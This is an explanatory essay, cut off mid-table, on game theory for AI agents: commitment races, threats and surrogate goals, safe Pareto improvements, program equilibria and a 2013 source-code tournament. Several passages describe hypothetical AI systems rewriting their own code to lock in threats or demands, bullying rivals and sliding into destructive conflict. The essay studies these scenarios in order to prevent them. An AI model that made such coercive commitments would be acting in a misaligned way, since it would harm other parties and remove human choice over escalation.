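Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6. Each driver then averages about 2.67 points, and they crash in one game out of 36 on average.

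A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view, has committed to daring. The other driver now gets 1 for swerving or −9 for daring too, so it swerves, and the committed driver earns 5. A driver who wasn't looking would not have swerved, so the committed driver gains from being read, and the driver who reads it loses.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo turned this into a general argument about AI agents that judge actions purely by their expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. If such an agent learns that its rival has committed to daring, it swerves, because a crash would be worse. If the rival has not committed, the agent commits to daring, because it expects the rival to swerve. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "cowards" and "bullies". Concern for reputation can restrain them, since an agent that yields once may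 invite further demands, but the stakes of a single encounter can be high enough to outweigh that concern.

The outcome of the race depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment. An agent that reads its rival's code before settling its own policy becomes the follower, even if it started writing its own code years earlier. It therefore has a reason to commit before it reads.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has already committed to daring. Otherwise, it expects the rival to read its code and respond. If the agent commits to daring without reading the rival's code, its expected payoff is 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.6. If it reads the code first, it swerves against a committed rival. Assume that it and an uncommitted rival would agree to swerve together. Its expected payoff is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. Committing blindly is better as long as the chance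 of a committed rival is below one in six. But if both agents make this calculation, both commit, and each gets −9.

More intelligent agents may still crash, because the race pushes them to commit while they still know little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two solutions often differ, so when the systems meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they are locked into war. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar failure in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60%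 of a resource before either sees what the other has done.

One objection to the argument is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight to the end, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems, unlike people, could bind themselves by editing their own code, that rivals could verify the edit, and that a powerful AI may be harder to retaliate against than a person. Another objection is that a system gullible enough to commit in haste would also fall for other now-or-never arguments, making it too incompetent to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. The post doesn't claim that commitment races are certain to be a serious problem.

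It is also unclear whether agents must submit to commitments they learn about. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that if both sides race and their demands overlap a little, the proposed solution keeps the overlap from escalating to disaster. The retreat seems logically right to me, because two agents that both commit without looking can make incompatible demands, so any protection has to work after both have committed.

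### Threats against a readable agent

A threat is a commitment to do something costly unless the target gives in. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Suppose leaving would cost Bob $400 and earn Alice $400, and the ads would cost Bob $1,000.

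If Bob's agent gives in with probability *q*, and Alice's program is bound to run the ads after a refusal, the threat earns her 400*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 500*q* − 100 on average, which is profitable whenever *q* is above 20%. If Alice can read the agent's code, she can look up *q* before deciding, so she has reason to threaten an agent that gives in half the time. Her threat is also more credible if Bob's agent can read her program and see that it is bound to follow through. Running the ads after a refusal only costs her money, so without a visible commitment Bob's agent might refuse, expecting her to back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency makes aggressive commitments more credible but also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

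Bob's obvious defence is to publish code that never gives in. If Alice reads it, she has no reason to make the threat. But some threateners may be unable to read the code, may not bother, or may have committed to their threats before Bob published it. Refusing them costs Bob $1,000 each time, while giving in would have cost $400. If every threatener would target an agent that gives in, refusing costs Bob less on average only when more than 60% of them read his code and stay away.

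A softer policy limits the damage. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 points, and one considers an even split fair. If the other demands 60, the first can accept with a probability just under 5/6, so that the demand earns slightly less than 50 on average. A rival that reads this policy gains nothing by demanding more than half, and a rival that doesn't read it still gets a deal most of the time. But about one in six demands for 60 leaves both agents with nothing, and two agents with different ideas of fairness will sometimes fail to agree even if both are sincere and use this policy.

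Language models have handled threats inconsistently. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to harmful ones. The tests used models from the time of GPT-4, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Surrogate goals

Bob can also try to make the threat harmless by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. For example, the agent might care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping $100 worth of negative ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same as the ads and is equally likely to work, so her bargaining position is unchanged. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing,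 whereas the ads would have cost him $1,000.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal does not hurt Alice, the threatener, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how strong her position is.

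Unless Alice can verify that the agent cares about both outcomes equally, she will stick to the ads. Even if she can verify this, she has no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this would backfire against a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and none worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players may tell the representatives to use only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently than the players do. These instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave every player at least as well off however the representatives would have played the original game.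 In their example, two countries both want to annex an oil-rich desert and fear a war if neither backs down. The countries would like their representatives to bargain exactly as they would under the threat of war, but with a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails.

Making the worst outcome less severe can leave players worse off. In Chicken, suppose each driver loses 2 points in a crash instead of 9, and nothing else changes. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver then dares with probability 2/5 instead of 1/6. Crashes become almost six times as common, and the average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.2. An improvement is safe only if it leaves the drivers' incentives unchanged.

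Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how to do this in a version of Chicken where the second driver has a third action, Concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0, whatever the first driver does. The second driver would never concede in the original game, because swerving always gives them at least 1. Before playing, the drivers sign a binding contract. Each then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the contract determines what they actually do.

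| Written choices (first, second) | Original payoffs | What the contract requires | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Second concedes, first pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 4 | 4, 4 |

Every original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles the player prefers, so the new game has the same equilibria as the old one. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver still writes "dare" with probability 1/6, but now averages 3.83 points instead of 2.67. Both drivers do at least as well under the contract even if they disagree about who would have won, with each expecting the other to swerve.

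The argument depends on two assumptions. Players never choose strictly dominated actions such as Concede, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in action names and payoff scale. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies which safe improvements follow from assumptions of this kind. The second assumption is natural for a program given only a payoff table, but less certain for a language model, whose choices may depend on the wording of the situation. The contract also requires that the drivers can bind themselves jointly and pay each other in a currency they value equally.

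A safe improvement may not exist. Without Concede, every outcome of Chicken except the crash already gives the drivers a total of 6, the most they can get. The payoffs 5 and 1 therefore have to stay as they are, and the only rescaling that preserves both also leaves every other payoff unchanged, including the −9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this with an outside bettor. The drivers agree that if both write "dare", both will swerve and each will pay 12 points to the holder of a security. Each still ends up with 3 − 12 = −9, so the incentives are unchanged, but nobody crashes. The drivers sell the security in advance and split the proceeds. A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium values it at 24/36, or two thirds of a point, and a sale at that price raises the drivers' expected total from 5.33 to 6.

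To see how often such methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did, but also tended to make choosing between them harder. Many games have several safe improvements, and each player may favour a different one, so the players must bargain again, this time over which improvement to adopt. Failing to agree does less harm at this stage because they can still fall back on the original game.

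A more basic objection is that a safe improvement is only better than having the representatives play the original game, and a principal may have other options. A driver who could throw out the steering wheel before the other driver arrives would be sure of getting 5, and no contract in the table offers more. Safe improvements therefore don't remove the incentive to commit first.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies principals who choose their programs based on their beliefs about what their rivals will submit. Its construction, called renegotiation, adds a clause to each program. The programs first work out what they would have done by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs contain the clause, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both principals.

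Renegotiation can tempt principals to demand more. Suppose two programs each demand 60 of 100 points and would normally get nothing. If the renegotiation clause instead gives each program 40, the amount it would have received by conceding, a high demand no longer carries any risk. Both principals might then raise their demands to 80, and the same rule would leave them with 20 each. A careful principal would accept the clause only from a rival who would have demanded just as much without it, which is hard to verify even by reading the rival's code.

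### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn its own money. A model passes if it gives in to both threats equally often.

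Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on suitable responses worked much better, as did splitting the task into three prompts. In the split version, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal, then rewrites that threat as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original. Keeping the prompts separate matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in.

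The researchers also checked whether the models had started protecting money from fire in general. In 1,216 scenarios where someone might burn money for other reasons, the three-prompt method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-prompt method produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

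No one in these experiments played the threatener, so they don't show whether a real adversary would choose to burn money. Alice would first have to be convinced that the agent treats the two threats alike. With access to the agent's prompts and model, she could test this as the researchers did, by running it many times on each threat and comparing how often it gives in.

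## Programs that compare or simulate each other's code

A program can commit to a rule that makes its action depend on the program it meets, rather than to a single action. Shops do this when they advertise a price and promise to match any competitor's. Such rules can contradict each other, as Kalai, Kalai and colleagues point out in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the wording of the other commitment, not on the price that results from it. Programs can do this by comparing their code as text. They can also run each other's code, but then they need another way to avoid an endless loop.

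### Program equilibrium and CliqueBot

Suppose that player 1 submits program *P* and player 2 submits program *Q*. Let *P*(*Q*) be the action that *P* picks when it receives the text of *Q*, and let *u*₁ be player 1's payoff in the base game. Player 1's payoff in the open-source game is

*U*₁(*P*, *Q*) = *u*₁(*P*(*Q*), *Q*(*P*)),

and player 2's payoff *U*₂ has the same form. The pair (*P*\*, *Q*\*) is a program equilibrium if

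*U*₁(*P*\*, *Q*\*) ≥ *U*₁(*P*, *Q*\*) for every program *P*, and
*U*₂(*P*\*, *Q*\*) ≥ *U*₂(*P*\*, *Q*) for every program *Q*.

*P* appears twice in the formula for *U*₁ because a new program may change player 1's own action and also changes what *Q* reads.

The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses the self-recognising program that McAfee and Howard found in the 1980s. Later authors call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs.

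```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's text = my text: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If both firms in the parts trade submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each firm earns 3. If the buyer instead submits a program with any different text, the supplier's CliqueBot defects because the texts differ. The buyer then earns 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3. The same is true for the supplier, so neither firm gains by changing its program.

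### Which payoffs an equilibrium can support

Tennenholtz extended this argument to every finite game. The result is a folk theorem, named after a similar theorem about repeated games that game theorists knew before anyone published it. According to the theorem, program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible here if the players can reach them on average by each choosing a mixed strategy independently, and individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax value.

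The proof builds a longer version of CliqueBot. Its text contains the strategy that each player should use and, for every pair of players *i* and *j*, the strategy *j* should use to punish *i*. A copy's move depends on which player it represents, so identical texts can produce different moves. If all the texts match, every program plays its player's strategy. If only player *i*'s text differs, all the others punish *i*, which holds *i* to its minimax value or less, so *i* gains nothing by deviating. Conversely, no equilibrium of a two-player game can give a player less than its minimax value, because the player could always submit a program that ignores its input and plays the strategy that secures that value.

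Independent randomising rules out some attractive outcomes. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player can fight or relinquish:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would each average 5 if they could toss a shared coin to decide who fights. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish. When each fights with probability *f*, each earns 2*f*² + 10*f*(1 − *f*) on average, which peaks at 3.125 when *f* = 5/8. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore covers equal payoffs only up to 3.125. Kalai and colleagues proved that two-player commitments can support every individually rational payoff that the players could reach with a shared coin or any other joint lottery, including 5 each.

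In their proof, the players create the coin themselves. Each submits a description of the joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two descriptions match, the commitments add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. In the game above, a result below 0.5 could mean that player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes, and any other result could mean the reverse. If one player's number is uniformly random, the result is too, so the other player can't bias the lottery. If the descriptions differ, both players use their fallback moves. In this game the fallback is to fight, so a player who deviates gets at most 2.

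In some games, a punishment works only if the deviator can't predict it, so the punishing player must choose the fallback move at random. Kalai and colleagues therefore exclude commitments that react to the rival's fallback move. A program that can read all of its rival's code could look that move up. Under their theorem, each player can also play the base game without any commitment and hide the chosen action from the rival's commitment.

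The two theorems cover the same payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard numbers, because independent randomising can produce every weighted average of the four outcomes. Mutual cooperation is one of many possibilities. For example, the two firms' programs could share a text under which the supplier always ships good parts and the buyer withholds payment 60% of the time. The buyer averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, and the supplier averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The supplier has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn it at most 1.

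Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If the supplier's program defects no matter what it reads, no program earns the buyer more than 1. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs that ignore their input and play the equilibrium strategies.

Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but not the only stable outcome, so the players still have to agree on an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, which is unlikely if they can't talk and fairly likely if they can. Even if they talk, they may not agree on which contract to sign, since a supplier offered the text that gives it a payoff of 1.2 can hold out for the one that gives it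 3.

The choice is easier in another of their examples, where a divorcing couple plays a Prisoner's Dilemma through lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, and flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. Each spouse can also go without a lawyer and simply cooperate or be aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is the natural choice because it never earns a spouse less than the alternatives and sometimes earns more. This reasoning fails when players may submit any program, because an opponent might cooperate only with some program other than CliqueBot.

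### One changed comment

CliqueBot cooperates only if both principals submit exactly the same text. Suppose the supplier's programmer adds a comment, a note for human readers that has no effect on what the program does:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    # approved by the legal department
    if opponent's text = my text: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Each program now finds that the other's text differs from its own, so both defect and each firm earns 1. Critch makes this point with an added comment in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld adds that an extra space would also prevent cooperation, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

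A programmer could have CliqueBot strip out comments and spaces before comparing, but it would still reject a rival that expresses the same rule in different code. Rice's theorem rules out a version that recognises every such rival. The principals could agree on the exact code in advance. That may be practical for a short program that makes one decision, but two companies that develop complicated agents separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to write identical code.

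Researchers usually call an equilibrium robust if such details don't destroy it, but they have no agreed definition. A program should clearly ignore harmless differences in an opponent's code, such as an extra space. It is less clear how it should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. CliqueBot always defects against such an opponent, which seems excessive, but a program that ignored the other 5% would encourage its opponents to defect occasionally.

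### Simulation with a small chance of cooperating

A program that runs its opponent's code responds to the opponent's behaviour, so comments and spaces in the code don't affect its response. But two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with εGroundedFairBot, where ε is a small probability that the programmer chooses.

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
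    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent on my text and copy its move
```

When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, with probability ε, the program cooperates without running another simulation, which ends the chain. Each earlier program then cooperates because the one it simulated did, so the two copies always cooperate.

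Let *E* be the expected number of program runs in a chain, including the original. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same kind. So *E* = 1 + (1 − ε)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/ε. The average is 20 runs when ε is 0.05 and 100 when ε is 0.01. Hutter notes the same rate of growth in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2021). The chance that a chain lasts more than *k* runs is (1 − ε)^*k*, which approaches zero as *k* grows, so the programs stop with probability 1. But no fixed time limit covers every case. With ε at 0.01, about one chain in a hundred is longer than 458 runs.

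Only one of the two programs needs the random exit. εGroundedFairBot eventually ends the chain of simulations even if its opponent always copies the simulated move. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot with different values of ε also cooperate. Random exits also produce a definite result when the players' rules contradict each other. Suppose one player matches the other's move and the other does the opposite, except that each cooperates outright with a small probability. Both then cooperate about half of the time.

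Oesterheld compares εGroundedFairBot to TIT FOR TAT. Cooperating outright corresponds to TIT FOR TAT's first move, and the opponent's simulated move corresponds to its last move. The same construction turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single play, as long as the strategy depends only on the opponent's previous move.

The table compares the two programs' average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ε at 0.05.

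| Opponent | CliqueBot earns | εGroundedFairBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the program | 3 | 3 |
| Copy with an added comment | 1 | 3 |
| Program that always cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Program that always defects | 1 | 0.95 |

εGroundedFairBot gives up two points against an opponent that always cooperates, because it copies a move that it could have exploited. It also isn't fully unexploitable, since it cooperates with a defector 5% of the time. And it can't win over CliqueBot, which defects against any text but its own. It does better with programs that respond to behaviour. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that it cooperates with programs that reach cooperation by proving facts about their opponents, essentially because playing against εGroundedFairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

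### How large ε can be

Making ε larger saves computing time but gives opponents more to exploit. A program that always defects earns 5 when εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This exceeds 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, only if ε is above 1/2. But an opponent can do better by defecting only some of the time.

Suppose the opponent defects with probability *q*. In simulation, εGroundedFairBot sees one random draw of this behaviour and copies it, so it defects with probability *p* = (1 − ε)*q*. The opponent's real move is a separate draw, independent of the simulated one. Its average payoff is therefore

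3(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + 5*q*(1 − *p*) + *qp* = 3 + 2*q* − 3*p* − *qp*.

Substituting (1 − ε)*q* for *p* gives

3 + (3ε − 1)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

When *q* is small, the *q*² term is negligible, so a little defection raises the opponent's average payoff if 3ε − 1 is positive, which means ε is above 1/3. When ε is 1/3 or less, neither term containing *q* can be positive, so no amount of defection helps. With ε at 0.4, for example, an opponent that always defects averages 2.6, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, but one that defects one time in six averages 3.017.

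This covers every possible deviation, not just programs that toss a coin. Any program that halts against εGroundedFairBot defects against it with some probability *q*, which is the same in the simulation as in the real game because the program receives the same input in both. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot therefore form a program equilibrium exactly when ε is greater than zero and at most 1/3.

The limit depends on the payoffs. The opponent gains 2 points when its rare defection meets cooperation (5 instead of 3), and loses 3 points (0 instead of 3) when εGroundedFairBot copies the defection, which happens with probability 1 − ε. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the gain would be 4 and the loss still at most 3, so no value of ε would make εGroundedFairBot an equilibrium. CliqueBot would still work, because it reacts to the other program's text before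 any defection happens.

### What simulation cannot enforce

The program does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation can start two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that for ε below 1/2, the chain of simulations then stops with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

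Sometimes a program can sustain cooperation by simulating only one of the other players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives 1 point to everyone, including itself, or keeps 2 points for itself. A program can pick one of the other two at random, simulate it and copy its move. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3, the same limit as before, although the game and the payoffs are different. This works because defecting in response to a defection punishes both other players at once. If a program has to punish a particular player, one simulation may not show who defected first, because the simulated player may be defecting only in response to a defection in its own simulation.

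Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers. All the programs receive the same random sequence. Each counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and treats this count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. A program at position 0 moves at once. A program at position 3 simulates all the players at positions 0, 1 and 2 by giving them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, then responds to the whole history of moves. Each simulated program is at an earlier position than the one simulating it, so the process must stop. The programs also have to store and reuse results, because otherwise they repeat the same simulations so often that the expected running time is infinite for small ε.

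With shared randomness, these programs can support any payoffs that any number of players could reach by a joint lottery, as long as every player gets more than its minimax value. To create the shared random sequence, each principal could put a random string in its program, and the programs could combine the strings, much as in the lottery of Kalai and colleagues. But the strings are finite, so a program that could detect the last position could infer that it wasn't in a simulation and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the strings are long, but they leave the question open.

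Without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers. The paper's counterexample has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 pieces and leaves the cooperators with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an even split that leaves everyone with 9 after fees, whatever the third pirate does. A lawyer hired by only one pirate can't stop a defector. Programs that compare texts can support full cooperation, because if one pirate deviates, the other two can both hire lawyers and hold the deviator to 9 pieces instead of 10.

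If the programs can only simulate each other, the first pirate can average more than 10 by using a program that defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs detect this in simulation at most three quarters of the time. The simulated result is also independent of her actual move, so they sometimes hire lawyers when she cooperates and sometimes trust her when she defects. If they respond with lawyers, she averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, she averages 10.66, because the rules let her keep her 14 pieces even when the others defect too. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no program that learns about the others only by running them can support full cooperation in this game, provided that programs can't punish by running forever.

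The problem disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The average payoff then doesn't depend on whether a punishment coincides with the actual defection, and simulation can again support every feasible payoff above the minimax values. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition when each player either gives the other 3 points or keeps 1, but not when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

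Running more than one simulation can also help. In a trust game from the same paper, a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it to a receiver. Money that is sent doubles to $6, and the receiver either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose the sender's program simulates the receiver once and sends the money if the simulated receiver returns the $4. A receiver that is greedy with probability *q* then earns (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) on average. This peaks at $2.25 when *q* is 1/4, so it pays to be greedy a quarter of the time. If the sender simulates twice and requires a fair result both times, the receiver earns

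(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is never more than the $2 it gets by always being fair. Cooper and colleagues' own general-purpose programs can't support this outcome without shared randomness, although the simpler pair can. Exactly which outcomes simulation can support in that setting is still an open question.

### When simulation costs something

Simulating a large AI system takes computing power, and often only one side can do it. Kovarík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do before choosing its own action. They find that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, the option to simulate creates equilibria that are better for both players.

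In the trust game without simulation, the receiver would keep everything, so the sender keeps its $3 and the receiver gets nothing. If the sender can pay $0.30 to see the receiver's move in advance, there is a new equilibrium in which the sender simulates two thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money without checking. The receiver is fair 90% of the time. The sender averages $3.60 and the receiver $2, so both are better off. More generally, at a price *c* the receiver is fair with probability 1 − *c*/3. If it were always fair, the sender would stop paying to check, and the receiver could then keep everything without being caught. Above $0.75, checking is no longer worth the price, and the sender goes back to keeping its $3.

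Kovarík and colleagues also find games in which the option to simulate leaves both players strictly worse off. This can happen when an activity that benefits both sides depends on secrecy. Suppose a hider and a guesser play matching pennies for one point, and each gets a half-point bonus if the hider agrees to take part. Without simulation, both average 0.5 points. If the guesser can give up 0.1 points to see the hider's coin, the hider expects to lose too often and takes part only 10% of the time. The hider's average payoff falls to zero and the guesser's to 0.05. The guesser would do better without the ability to simulate, but as long as it has that ability, the hider can't trust it not to simulate.

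The gains from trust depend on what a simulation reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) considers a player that can randomise in a way the simulator can't foresee, so that a simulation reveals only its probabilities. In the trust game, the receiver would program itself to be fair just over 75% of the time, barely enough to make sending the money better than keeping it. The sender would average about $3, the same as if it had kept the money, so it has no reason to pay for a simulation. Simulation can still help in this setting if, for example, the sender can choose how much to entrust to the receiver.

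### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen organised a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with visible source code on the online forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted one program in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, and every program played every other once. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. If it failed to return one, it was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if it had defected. Programs couldn't open files, so a program that used its own source code had to contain instructions for reproducing it. The highest scorer won half a bitcoin.

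The tournament Mennen described in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* had 21 entries. The top three programs all ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Each pair played only one game, so luck played a large part. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points even though they behaved identically. A commenter later ran the tournament another 100 times, and the order changed.

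| Entrant | How the program behaved | Tournament score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with the three programs that always cooperate, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Never cooperated | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
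| rpglover64 | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.0 |

Quinn's delay targeted programs that simulate their opponents. A program that ran Quinn's code twice would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. The delay gained Quinn no points, but it lowered a rival's total, which is useful when only the top score wins a prize. Some participants objected that the prize had turned a game in which both players could gain into a contest for rank.

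The selbram program was designed to check that its opponent could correctly reproduce its own text, then simulate the opponent and copy its move. Its author expected many similar programs to cooperate with it, but hardly any did. It still did well because other entrants had left themselves open to exploitation. A commenter found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with a program that always defects. The entry that finished last chose its move partly by searching for words such as "quine" in its opponent's code.

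Across the reruns, the entrants averaged 29.5 points. They would have scored 40 each if everyone had cooperated and 20 if everyone had defected, so they got about half of the possible gain. This is weak evidence about whether program equilibria are stable, since hardly any entries were designed to work as a matching pair. It does show that access to source code helps programmers little if they have neither agreed on a common text nor found a reliable way to test what an opponent will do.

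In a later tournament on the prediction market Manifold, entrants wrote short JavaScript programs and could bet on which one would win. Many programs again relied on simple text checks, such as cooperating with any opponent whose code contained a string that would by itself mean "cooperate". Filan, who took part, thinks these checks were better than nothing for entrants who couldn't write something smarter. Each person could submit up to three programs, and Filan realised too late that an entrant could exploit this by submitting two programs that cooperated only with the third and betting on the third to win.

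## Programs that prove facts about each other's code

The tournament entrants who searched an opponent's code for revealing strings wanted to predict its move without running it. A mathematical proof can predict the move reliably. Unlike CliqueBot, a program that proves its opponent will cooperate is not affected by extra comments and spaces in the opponent's code. It also needs no random exit to escape an endless chain of simulations.

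### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that opponent cooperates with FairBot: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Any program can be encoded as a number, so a claim about a program's output becomes a claim about numbers, which Peano arithmetic may be able to prove. FairBot cooperates only when there is such a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so no opponent can exploit it as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

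Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so mutual defection also looks consistent. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Write ⊢ φ when Peano arithmetic proves the sentence φ. Write □φ for the sentence "Peano arithmetic proves φ", which is itself a claim about numbers. Löb's theorem is

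if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

In words, if Peano arithmetic proves that φ is true whenever φ is provable, then it proves φ. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove □φ → φ for every φ, even though a proof should guarantee truth. For example, let φ be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that Peano arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, which is equivalent to its being consistent. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

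The condition does hold for two FairBots, because each one's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Let *A* be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Step | Peano arithmetic proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □*B* → *A* | Code of the first FairBot |
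| 2 | □*A* → *B* | Code of the second FairBot |
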